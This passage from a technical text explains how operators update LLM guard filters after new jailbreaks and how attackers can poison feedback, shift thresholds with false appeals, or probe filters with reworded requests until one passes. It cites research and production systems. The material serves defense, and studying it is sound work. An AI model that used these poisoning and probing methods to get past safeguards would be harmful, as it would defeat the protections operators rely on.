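Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed doing this as soon as a new attack appears. They argue that developers have not managed to build a defense that withstands every attack, so they should also prepare to block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Their method has three main steps:

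1. Collect at least one successful example of each new attack.
2. Have a language model write many similar attacks that ask for other harmful things.
3. Retrain the guard model on these attacks and on ordinary requests, then reset its threshold to keep the old refusal rate.

The retraining method was tested on six attack strategies with three main models, all protected by Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, the language model made 1,000 attempts to write variants of the attack. After one example per strategy, retraining reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions that weren't in the training data by a factor of more than 15.

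When the researchers retrained the guard on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, counting both familiar and altered versions. Adding all the generated variants reduced this to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching patterns from the same examples. These patterns worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect when the attack changed.

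The refusal rate on ordinary requests rose only slightly, but that result is probably optimistic because the ordinary requests used for training and for measuring refusals both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have partly learned to recognize WildChat's style. An application with different users might have more refusals.

The method also depends on detecting successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that a check can identify harmful answers after users have received them. Detecting attacks late may be acceptable if an attacker needs many conversations to do serious damage, but as Peng and colleagues point out, it is poor protection if one answer could help someone make a biological weapon.

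### Rapid response in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial guard model. Most updates begin when Sangfor's security team finds a new attack or a customer reports one. The system also searches live traffic for requests that are unlike the training data. It measures how far each request is in meaning from its nearest training examples, and keeps the request if that distance is above the 99th percentile of the same distances within the training data. Because this threshold is set from the training data and not from live traffic, the system can select more requests when something new appears. Staff review a group of similar requests once it reaches 30.

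After staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 examples for training the guard, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new way to disguise requests, the system applies the disguise to both harmful and harmless requests so that the guard doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. If the threat is a new kind of harm, such as gambling, the harmless examples concern the same subject and include requests for material that discourages gambling.

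The system then tests the current guard on these examples. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. This corrects a guard that blocks too little or too much on a particular type of request. Before its updates, Sangfor's guard caught only 43% of requests that promoted gambling, but blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. A guard trained only on the difficult gambling examples wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless requests about gambling, compared with 1.5% when the training data also included some easy ones.

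An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat. In the first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, in which the models that write the examples are weak.

The results come from a real product, but "dealt with" means that the guard passed Sangfor's own test, not that the attacks stopped. The strongest evidence is the final version's F1 of between 92 and 97 on three test sets that the researchers built from other teams' published attacks. They also report little overall change on general safety benchmarks. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it wouldn't learn from an attack spread over a long conversation.

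Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when its detector finds unusual prompts. It did well on new disguises, but it never adapted to two kinds of misinformation because their wording looked ordinary. On one of these, its F1 was 19, while Sangfor's updated guard scored 99. Drift monitors have the same weakness, because a new kind of harm doesn't always look unusual.

### Turning reports into rules

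Retraining suits attacks that would be harmful in any application, but it is less suited to local rules, such as whether a hospital assistant may share a patient's details with a particular department. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning such rules from reported mistakes without retraining the guard model.

LiSA collects reports of wrong decisions and, at the end of each day, uses a language model to turn them into general rules in plain English. For example, a rule might allow employees to share public information even if their job involves confidential records. When a new request arrives, LiSA finds the most relevant rules and adds them to the prompt of the guard model, which still makes the decision.

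General rules can be too broad, so when similar cases have received different labels, LiSA also writes narrower rules that describe how the cases differ. For the network administrator, one rule might allow testing an office network with written permission, and another might forbid it when the user can't name the network's owner.

The software uses a general rule only when there is enough evidence for it. It counts the reports that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c). It then calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right, which is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c. The rule has to reach 0.55. Without contradictions, the estimate is:

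0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule with one supporting report scores 0.22, and a rule with four scores 0.549, just below the limit. With five, the score is 0.61, so the software can start using the rule. If one report contradicts the rule, it needs about seven supporting reports. Kim and colleagues don't use simple accuracy because it would be 100% after a single supporting report.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two collections of privacy decisions and one of harmful tasks for AI agents. The tests simulated five or ten days, with 50 or 60 requests per day. To imitate unreliable users, they randomly mislabeled some reports. The table shows F1 on separate test cases, averaged over the three collections, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard model. ReasoningBank is an existing method that they adapted. Like LiSA, it produces general rules, but it lacks LiSA's narrower rules and evidence requirement.

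| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model without updates | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, removing the narrower rules hurt LiSA's score more than removing the evidence requirement (0.931 versus 0.959). With 20% wrong labels, removing the evidence requirement lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing it with simple accuracy lowered the score to 0.883.

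The reports in these tests were much more complete than an operator could expect. LiSA received a report of every mistake, including every harmful request that the guard had allowed, whereas real users report few of those. Kim and colleagues call the feedback sparse because it covered only mistakes. The wrong labels in the tests were also random and independent, but real ones may come from attackers or from a group of users who all object to the same policy.

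The evidence count can also overstate support for a new rule. The language model receives all of a day's reports together and may write up to three rules from them. Each new rule starts with a supporting count equal to the number of reports that day with the same label, regardless of subject. If five reports are labeled "refuse" and only one concerns medical records, a new rule against sharing medical records can start with five supporting reports and take effect immediately. Later contradictions would lower its score, but counting only reports on the same subject would be safer.

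### Controls on each update

An update that fixes one mistake can cause others, so an operator needs to test each new version before release. The basic tool is a frozen test set, a collection of labeled requests that stays the same across versions and is never used for training. If the test set changed along with the filter, the operator couldn't tell which change had caused a better result.

A frozen test set becomes less reliable with reuse because each version tested, like each candidate threshold, is another chance for a poor one to pass by luck. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can produce classifiers that fit a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular attacks by human testers as well. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier worked, so the operator should test the whole system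 after an update.

Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below that of the version in use on any earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. If it is between 90 and 95, the system runs another round of training. After a second failure, staff take over.

The limit on losses applies to each update separately, so a guard could lose 5 points on the same threat in each of six updates, 30 in total, without breaking the rule. A second limit, measured from a fixed earlier version, would prevent this. Losses did not accumulate this way at Sangfor, where F1 on requests disguised in classical Chinese was 96.7 when the guard first learned to recognize them and 96.2 five versions later.

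A guard can reach an F1 of 95 on a balanced test set while blocking 5% of harmless requests, so the operator should set a separate limit on false positives and use a shadow deployment to check that the guard stays within it.

The old and new versions can run on the same live traffic so that reviewers can concentrate on requests that only one version flags. Suppose the old version flags 5,000 requests in a day and the new one flags 5,500, with 4,500 flagged by both. Reviewers label 200 of the 1,000 requests that only the new version flags and find that 5% are harmful. They also label 200 of the 500 that only the old version flags and find that 20% are harmful. The new version therefore catches about 50 attacks that the old one missed, but misses about 100 that the old one caught. It also adds about 950 false flags and removes about 400. At the costs given earlier, the new version is worse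 by about 55,500 a day, even though it flags more requests and might have passed a test on the new threat.

Automatic threshold rules also need limits. An operator might let the threshold move by at most 0.02 a day and keep it between 0.75 and 0.9. With η at 0.01, three false flags would reach the daily limit if nothing offset them. While the threshold is at a limit, the long-run guarantee on false positives no longer holds, so the software should alert someone.

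The operator needs to save each version's classifier, thresholds, prompt and any learned rules together, so that it can quickly restore the old version if an update turns out badly. Rollback also brings back the weakness the update was meant to fix. Until a better version is ready, the operator could send requests that resemble attacks on that weakness to a reviewer or a less capable model.

After restoring an earlier classifier, the operator also has to find and remove the data that caused the mistake. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model, so a discarded version doesn't affect the next one's starting point. But each new version also trains on all the data kept from earlier rounds, and any mislabeled examples would cause the same mistake again. LiSA likewise rebuilds its rules from everything it has stored, so a deleted rule could return at the next daily update. In both systems,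 finding the bad data requires a record of where each example or report came from.

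## Poisoning of the feedback by attackers

When the filter blocks an intruder's request, the intruder can file the same appeal that a network administrator would. If a reviewer accepts the appeal and the filter learns from it, the intruder has poisoned the filter. Honest feedback can also mislead a filter, because some mistakes are discovered more often than others, but attackers choose their feedback to do damage.

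*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out common terms for such attacks. It describes data poisoning as an attacker controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker may want the filter to miss harmful requests. Or the attacker may want it to block so many harmless requests that it becomes useless, or that the operator loosens it or switches it off, which can let harmful requests through later.

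Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classify attacks along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the filter learns, while an exploratory attack exploits weaknesses it already has.
- Security violation: an integrity attack causes misses, while an availability attack causes false positives.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns a particular request or a narrow group of them, while an indiscriminate attack affects a broad class.

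Poisoning is a causative attack, meaning that the attacker influences the data the filter learns from. Such attacks can be targeted or indiscriminate, and they can cause the filter to allow harmful requests (an integrity attack) or block legitimate ones (an availability attack). A company that got a filter to block a rival's security tests would be carrying out a targeted availability attack. These properties are independent, so a defense that works against one combination may fail against another.

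Attackers can also corrupt different parts of the feedback.

| What the attacker corrupts | To make the filter miss harm | To make it block too much |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Appeal against correct blocks | Report harmless requests as harmful |
| Examples | Send harmless requests that resemble a planned attack | Send harmful requests that resemble honest ones |
| Mix of traffic | Send many high-scoring requests to raise a percentile threshold | Send many low-scoring requests to lower it |

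Corrupted examples are harder to find than corrupted labels because a reviewer who checks their labels will find them correct. NIST uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. When the attacker manipulates only the mix of requests, every request may be genuine and correctly labeled.

### Thresholds that attackers can move

Suppose a filter raises its threshold by 0.01 each time a reviewer accepts an appeal. Thirty accepted false appeals would then move the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80. For the earlier example detector, ten would move it from 0.80 to 0.90 and increase missed attacks from 200 to 400 a day.

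The rule that tracks errors doesn't prevent this, because its long-run guarantee applies to the labels it receives, whether or not they are correct. If attackers get harmful requests labeled harmless, the rule meets its target for false positives by letting more attacks through.

The limits described earlier for automatic threshold rules help here too. With a cap of 0.02 on the daily change, the thirty appeals take 15 days to have their full effect, which gives the operator time to notice. A fixed range gives stronger protection, because if the threshold must stay between 0.45 and 0.55, no number of appeals can raise it to 0.80. But both limits also restrict the threshold when the appeals are honest and it should be 0.80.

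A rolling percentile is open to attack even without appeals. The filter described earlier blocks the top 0.1% of the last 100,000 requests. If attackers send 100 requests that score higher than all the others, they use up the whole quota, and a real attack that scores 0.95 gets through. To keep the quota full at 10 million requests a day, attackers would need to send about 10,000 junk requests a day. Pushing the threshold down takes far more traffic. Attackers would have to send half of all requests to double the share of honest requests that the filter blocks.

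The operator can calculate the percentile from a trusted sample of traffic instead, or set a ceiling on the threshold. With a ceiling of 0.9, the filter blocks the attack that scores 0.95 no matter how many junk requests arrive. But the filter will then flag more than 0.1% of traffic during a flood, so reviewers can no longer count on a steady workload.

### Spam filters and anomaly detectors

Spam filters faced this problem long before AI filters did. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguished attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that cause false positives by making innocent words look suspicious. It described a 2004 test in which researchers added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In two experiments, the filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

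In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a stronger attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. They assumed the victim regularly retrained the filter on incoming mail. The attacker could send messages but couldn't change their labels, and the victim correctly labeled every attack message as spam. These messages contained many ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat legitimate mail that used the same words as spam.

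With 10,000 messages in the training set, about 100 attack messages (1%) made the filter useless. One version of the attack caused it to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set. Limiting the number of messages from each sender would therefore do little good without also limiting their length.

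Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted attack meant to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the message, the attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 target messages.

They then tried moving the thresholds to compensate for the broad attack. SpamBayes has two thresholds, with an "unsure" category between them, much like a review band. The new thresholds kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder. But because the attack had damaged the ranking of messages, which moving thresholds can't repair, nearly all the spam became "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

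An attacker can also shift a detector gradually, with each step small enough to look normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies this in a simple detector that represents each web request as a point. The detector calculates the center of the requests it has accepted and flags any new request more than a fixed distance from that center. An attacker can send requests just inside that distance, all on the side nearest the attack they eventually want to send. The detector accepts these requests and includes them in its average, so the center moves toward that attack.

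The speed of this movement depends on the detector's memory. Let D be the distance the center has moved, measured in units of r, let n be the number of requests in the initial training set, and let i be the number of poisoned requests. If the detector remembers everything, each new request matters less than the last:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it remembers only n requests at a time, as a detector that adapts to change has to do, the center keeps moving at the same speed:

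D = i/n

To move the center by 5r, the attacker needs about 147 poisoned requests for every original one in the first case, but only five in the second. These formulas assume that the attacker controls all the new data.

If the attacker controls only a share ν of the new data, honest requests pull the center back toward its starting point. The farther it has moved, the harder they pull. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the center can never move farther than:

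D = ν / (1 − ν)

For an attacker who controls 5% of the data, the limit is 0.053, even after an unlimited number of requests. Using real web traffic, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data to succeed, depending on which of 20 types of attack they used. In a simulation of the attack that needed the largest share, the attacker failed with 14% of the data and succeeded with 16%.

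The limit is reassuring only if the filter learns from all its traffic. In the example application, 5.5% of the 10 million daily requests is 550,000, which would be hard to hide. But a filter that learns only from appeals might receive 100 honest ones a day, and six false appeals would then make up more than 5.5% of the data. An AI filter would have different critical shares, but a small stream of feedback would still be much easier to poison than a large stream of traffic.

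Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning about 1% of the training data in a rapid-response pipeline for AI filters could cause mass false alarms or missed attacks.

### Defenses and their costs

The safest feedback comes from staff, contracted testers and customers whose identity the operator has checked, so an operator can let only these sources influence the filter. But that excludes most users, whose needs may be different. Suppose only 20 of the 100 honest appeals a day come from verified accounts. The operator would no longer hear from the students and hobbyists behind many of the other 80, and two false appeals from stolen verified accounts would make up 9% of the appeals it counts. The operator therefore still needs to limit how much each verified source can contribute.

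With a limit per account, 30 appeals from one attacker might count as one and move the threshold by 0.01 instead of 0.30. The attacker can open 30 accounts, so the limit works best when accounts cost money or require an identity check. The limit also reduces the influence of honest users who have a lot to report, such as a security firm whose 500 employees share one account.

How far an attacker can distort the feedback also depends on how the operator combines it across accounts. Barreno and colleagues suggest comparing methods by their breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must corrupt to push the result as far as they like. If nothing limits the size of a value, one extreme value can move an average any distance, while an attacker needs about half the values to do the same to a median. However, a median also ignores honest minorities, such as security professionals whose work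 the filter blocks.

A frozen test set can serve as trusted reference data if staff collected it before anyone outside could influence the filter. The operator can also include other trusted examples in every training run, so that outside feedback never exceeds a fixed share of the training data. Both methods become less useful as the data ages. A reference set from January contains no examples of a coding tool released in June, so poison that affects only requests from that tool would pass the test. Keeping the set current means paying people to label new requests, some of which attackers may have sent.

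Barreno and colleagues tested a more direct method called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). To check a candidate training example, the operator trains one classifier with it and one without it, then compares their accuracy on messages with known labels. The operator rejects the example if it lowers accuracy much more than an ordinary message usually does.

The RONI defense rejected every message from the broad attacks on SpamBayes. When one version of the attack poisoned 1% of the training messages, the filter recognized only 47% of legitimate mail without RONI and 95% with it. Without an attack, RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognized fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had made the filter less accurate.

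RONI was much weaker against targeted attacks, since poison aimed at one future message may not affect the messages used for the test. When the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. The filter then recognized the target as legitimate 21% of the time, up from 0% without RONI.

The method also made training about 100 times slower, even for a simple spam filter. Testing each example separately would be impractical for a large guard model, because if one training run took two hours, 4,000 examples would take 8,000 hours. The operator could instead leave out all the examples from one source at a time. With 20 sources, that would take 40 hours, but it would miss an attacker who had spread the poisoned examples thinly among them. Barreno and colleagues also warn that RONI may reject correctly labeled examples of a new kind of spam because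 they differ from the filter's existing training data, even though a filter needs such examples to learn about new attacks.

Delaying updates leaves time for the other checks. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. If the rate is too high, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier version. This check supports the limit on D, because honest requests can pull the center back only while the detector accepts them. In their tests, the detector normally had a false positive rate of 0.1%, and they recommended a limit of 0.5%. With this limit included, the formula gives a cap of 0.058 on the average movement for an attacker with 5% of the data, slightly above the earlier 0.053.

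Holding the data for 24 hours also lets the operator of an AI filter delete an account's feedback before the filter learns from it, if the operator suspends the account for abuse in that time. But an attacker can get around this by waiting until the 24 hours have passed before abusing the account. The automatic stop also creates a weakness, because an attacker who can push the false positive rate above 0.5% can halt all updates, including one that would block the attacker's next method.

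Human approval works well for false appeals, where a reviewer can ask for evidence, and for unusual changes to the threshold. It takes much more time for training data. Sangfor's system, described earlier, generates about 4,000 examples per update and needs only two hours of human work. Reading all 4,000 at two minutes each would take 133 hours. Reading a random 200 would take under seven hours and, if 1% of the examples were poisoned, would include at least one poisoned example about 87% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it. Clean-label poison does its damage through a pattern across many examples, so the reviewer should also check how the retrained filter behaves before approving it.

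### Certified bounds

With these defenses alone, an operator can't know how much damage an attacker could still do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the damage for some simple learning methods. The limit holds for any attacker who meets the paper's assumptions, including one who watches every update and adapts to it. Earlier guarantees of this kind mostly covered attackers who corrupt a dataset once, before training begins.

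The threat model assumes that each new example has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned and that poisoned examples must stay within a known range. It places no limits on what the attacker knows.

The first two assumptions matter, for example, when a filter keeps a running average of risk scores. Suppose honest requests average 0.1. If 1% of the scores are poisoned and no score can exceed 1, the average can't settle above 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.109. If 5% are poisoned, the limit is 0.145. But if the software accepts impossible values, such as the score of 1,945 that Leong traced to a parsing error, poisoning 1% of the scores with that value can raise the average to about 19.5.

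For classifiers, the calculation is harder because the effect of an example depends on what the classifier has already learned. Let θ be the classifier's current settings, z the attacker's next example, θ′ the settings after the update, and L(θ) the damage that the current settings cause. For a suitable function λ of the settings, Bose and colleagues prove:

long-run average damage ≤ the maximum, over all θ and z, of L(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

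The expectation E averages over whether the next example is honest or poisoned. The bound holds because rises and falls in λ cancel, leaving only the difference between its first and last values. Averaged over a long series of updates, that difference approaches zero, so the average damage can't exceed the maximum on the right. Different choices of λ give different bounds, and the researchers search for one that makes the bound as low as possible.

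The researchers worked this out for two tasks, estimating an average and training a linear classifier, which decides from a weighted sum. To make these methods more robust, they either add random noise to the updates or use regularization, which keeps the weights small. Both can reduce accuracy without an attack, so the researchers choose the settings by weighing ordinary performance against the certified limit.

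Bose and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell apart two kinds of image, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. They tried three kinds of attack, and the damage always stayed below the certified limit. The damage from the worst possible attack lies between what they observed and that limit. They also trained a linear model on HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of chatbot answers, to predict how helpful or correct an answer was. With badly chosen settings, this model was vulnerable to attack, and its certified limits were correspondingly high.

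An operator could perhaps use such a bound for a small classifier that combines several detectors' scores. The method doesn't yet cover guard models, and Bose and colleagues leave its extension to deep learning for future work. The bound also depends on knowing ε. If an operator assumes that 1% of the feedback is poisoned and an attacker with many accounts supplies 10%, the bound doesn't apply. Even when it applies, it limits only the long-run average, so the filter could still fail badly for a day.

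### Slow updates and fast ones

Most of these defenses take time, and a new attack keeps working until the filter has learned to block it. Suppose a new attack gets 200 harmful requests a day past the filter. The operator can release an update after one day with few checks, or after five days with thorough ones. The fast update prevents 800 harmful requests from getting through. But if it is poisoned, suppose it lets through 200 extra harmful requests a day until somebody notices. If that takes d days and the thorough checks would have caught the poison, the fast update is better when:

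probability of poisoning < 800 / (200 × d) = 4 / d

If the operator would notice the poison in five days, the fast update is better unless the chance of poisoning is above 80%. If noticing it would take 100 days, that limit drops to 4%. Random audits and shadow comparisons with older versions make fast updates safer because they shorten the time a poisoned version stays in use. The harm from a miss doesn't affect the comparison, since both sides are measured in the same kind of harm.

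The operator can also loosen the filter more slowly than it tightens it. Loosening can usually wait, because a few more days of false positives do limited harm, although the harm is serious for people whose work the filter blocks. Tightening is more urgent, but attackers who want the filter to block too much can exploit a fast process for adding stricter rules. The operator should therefore check that an emergency rule flags very little of the trusted harmless traffic before deploying it, and the rule should expire after a few days unless somebody renews it. Using a fallback instead of refusing requests would further reduce the harm from a bad rule.

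An operator can also run several versions of the classifier together, such as one that is frozen, one that updates monthly and one that updates daily. Barreno and colleagues describe methods that combine such "experts" according to their past performance. In some settings, the combination's average loss approaches that of the best single expert, even though nobody knows in advance which one that will be. An attacker then has to defeat the whole group instead of one classifier. However, the operator has to run every version and needs reliable labels to judge them. If the operator judged them by user feedback, an attacker could poison the weights given to each version.

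### Standards and law

NIST offers guidance on these attacks but cautions that many defenses are empirical, adopted because they seemed to work in practice, and that new attacks may defeat them. It also notes that no one has proved the widely used learning algorithms secure the way some cryptography has been proved secure. The limits proved by Kloft and Laskov and by Bose and colleagues apply only to simple algorithms and restricted attackers.

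Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized people to change their behavior. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning (the manipulation of training data). If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

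These duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and safety components of certain regulated products. Blocking requests doesn't by itself make a filter on a general-purpose chatbot high-risk. Article 15 would probably apply to the same filter if it were part of a system for screening job applicants.

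## Probing of the filter by attackers

An operator can protect a filter from poisoned feedback by never letting it learn from users, but attackers can still probe it. Probing means sending requests to learn from the answers how the filter decides. Unlike poisoning, it doesn't change the filter. For example, an intruder who wants help attacking an office network might reword the question after every refusal until one version gets through. A frozen filter is in one respect the easiest to probe, because what the intruder learns about it stays true.

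### What each answer reveals

Most answers that help an attacker also help an honest user, so hiding them has a price.

| Answer | What an attacker can learn | What an honest user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | How close the request came to passing | Little |
| Reason | Which policy or detector objected | How to explain the request or apply for access |
| Plain refusal | That this version failed | Knowledge that an appeal is needed |
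| Delay | Possibly that a second detector checked the request | Nothing |
| Silent change | Little, unless the attacker can recognize a weaker answer | Nothing, and perhaps false confidence in the answer |

Suppose a filter refuses requests that score above 0.8. An attacker's first request scores 0.92, and a reworded version scores 0.85. The attacker can't tell the two refusals apart unless the filter also displays the scores, which would show that the rewording helped.

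Response times can leak information about a request's risk score. In a cascade, only escalated requests wait for the second detector, so a slow answer may mean that the score fell in the review band. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a check on the request alone can finish while the main model is still processing the request, so the check adds no visible delay.

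### How many answers an attacker needs

Suppose a payment filter declines every payment above a hidden limit, which could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. An attacker can rule out half of the remaining possibilities with each test payment, so ten payments are enough to find the limit (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Twenty could find it among more than a million possibilities.

This works because payments have a natural order. If the filter declines $600, it will also decline $700. Requests in ordinary language have no such order. The administrator's question can vary in purpose, wording, language and the facts it includes, and nobody can predict which version the filter will score as riskier. Twenty independent either-or choices produce over a million versions, and the filter's decision on one may be little help in predicting its decision on the next. An attacker also needs a version that still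 produces the harmful answer, and the changes that make a request look innocent may make it useless.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a formal question. Earlier work had assumed that attackers knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek assumed instead that an attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it allows, and can ask for its decision on any other. Each message x has a cost a(x) to the attacker. For a spammer, the cost might be the number of words that differ from the best sales pitch. With c(x) = 0 for allowed messages, the attacker wants to get close to

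minimum cost = the smallest a(x) among all messages with c(x) = 0

The attacker only has to find one message that the filter allows and that is close to the one they want to send, which doesn't require learning the whole filter. The question is whether they can find it with a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

How close an attacker can get to the smallest change that gets a message past a filter depends on the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close as desired if the filter bases its decisions on a weighted sum of continuous measurements. If the features are instead yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears, even determining whether one feature ever affects the decision is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An attacker who counts every change equally can still find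 an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. No clever strategy exists for some filters, such as one that allows only two messages, because knowing one of them gives no clue to the other.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the positive results to a wider family of filters, whose allowed or blocked inputs form a region without dents or holes. The number of queries needed to learn the region's boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find a nearly optimal way around it need not. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter is safe just because it is too complicated to copy.

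These proofs assume that the attacker knows which features matter and can write a message with any combination of them. Lowd and Meek call this an idealization, and it fits a word-counting spam filter much better than a guard model that reads whole sentences. Real requests are difficult to order, but that difficulty doesn't reliably protect a filter. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that block-or-allow answers alone can be enough to defeat deployed classifiers.

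### Coarser answers and random decisions

Hiding scores still slows attackers down. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) write in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that operators of image classifiers can easily hamper attacks that rely on displayed probabilities by cutting off digits or adding noise. Attacks that use only the final decision still work, but they need many similar queries, often up to tens of thousands.

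If the operator also hides the reason for a refusal, honest users lose more, because an administrator who is told only that the request failed won't know that a testing contract or an application for verified access might help. As a reasonable compromise, the operator can name the broad policy area without giving a score, and can give verified users more detail.

Another idea is to make the filter less predictable by switching between classifiers at random. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first proved that predictability is a general problem. If a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can efficiently learn an accurate copy. Switching between two classifiers limits the accuracy of that copy. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of requests, and the filter uses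 the first with probability p, the best copy has an error rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If a filter switches equally between two classifiers that disagree on 10% of requests, the attacker is left with an error rate of 5%, and if they disagree on 1%, it is 0.5%. In tests on email, the benefit shrank as the training sets grew, because the two classifiers became more alike. Switching also makes the filter less accurate. If one classifier is wrong on 3% of requests and the other on 5%, equal switching raises the filter's own error rate from 3% to 4%. Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender should usually either switch equally or not at all. Equal switching was best against highly targeted attacks, while using only the better classifier was typically best against indiscriminate ones.

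But an attacker doesn't need a copy if trying again is enough, as it was when the operator released some blocked requests at random. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose that 100 intruders each have a different attack. A fixed filter that misses 5% of attacks lets five intruders through and refuses the other 95 however often they repeat their requests. The random filter also lets about five through on the first attempt, but after 20 attempts each, about 64 have succeeded, and after 100, nearly all have.

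In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage attackers gain by trying repeatedly against a randomized defense, as children keep asking until their parents give in. They tested a defense that adds random noise to copies of a small photograph and takes a majority vote on what it shows. Even with 100 copies per vote, the defense did worse against repeated attempts than a version that used the same noise every time.

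They also argue that randomness adds little even against attackers who know how a defense works. The evidence is mixed. Two of the three defenses they tested did about as well without randomness, but the third classified 67% of attacked images correctly with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised its accuracy from 67% to 83%.

A safer way to use two different classifiers is to run both on every request and block any request that either one flags. An attacker then gains nothing by repeating a request, although the filter will block more harmless ones. The operator should also check for accidental randomness, because a guard model that samples its words may give different verdicts on the same text. Storing the first verdict and reusing it prevents this for exact repeats, but a slightly altered request could still get a different verdict.

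### Limits on accounts

Rate limits restrict how many attempts a prober can make in a given time. Suppose a prober needs 20,000 requests, half of which the filter flags. With one account, this would take 100 days under a limit of 200 requests a day, and 1,000 days under a limit of ten flags a day. Most honest users would never notice the flag limit, because someone who sends 100 requests a day to a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% gets about one false flag every 20 days. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in a day under either limit.

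Identity checks make it harder for attackers to obtain accounts for probing the filter. They also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they require the operator to hold more personal data. An operator can reduce these problems by requiring identity checks only for requests in the most dangerous categories.

Suspending accounts after repeated flags is harsher, and its mistakes are concentrated in a small group. In an earlier example, a filter flagged 2% of harmless requests from security professionals and 0.01% of everyone else's. If each person sends 500 requests a month, a professional gets ten false flags on average and any other user gets 0.05. If the flags are independent, a rule that suspends accounts after three flags in a month would suspend nearly every professional but only about 1 in 50,000 other honest users. A person should therefore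 review an account before the operator suspends it.

Suspending or banning accounts may be one of the better defenses against automated probing, because probing sets off many flags. Davies and colleagues tested OpenAI's classifier with accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. A suspension that comes days later also reveals less to the attacker, who can't tell which request caused it.

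### Detecting probing across requests

Davies and colleagues conclude that operators should monitor many requests together as well as checking single exchanges. Like the running totals that track risk within one conversation, this monitoring is a form of stateful detection, but it looks for suspicious similarities and sequences among a prober's requests, which may each look unremarkable.

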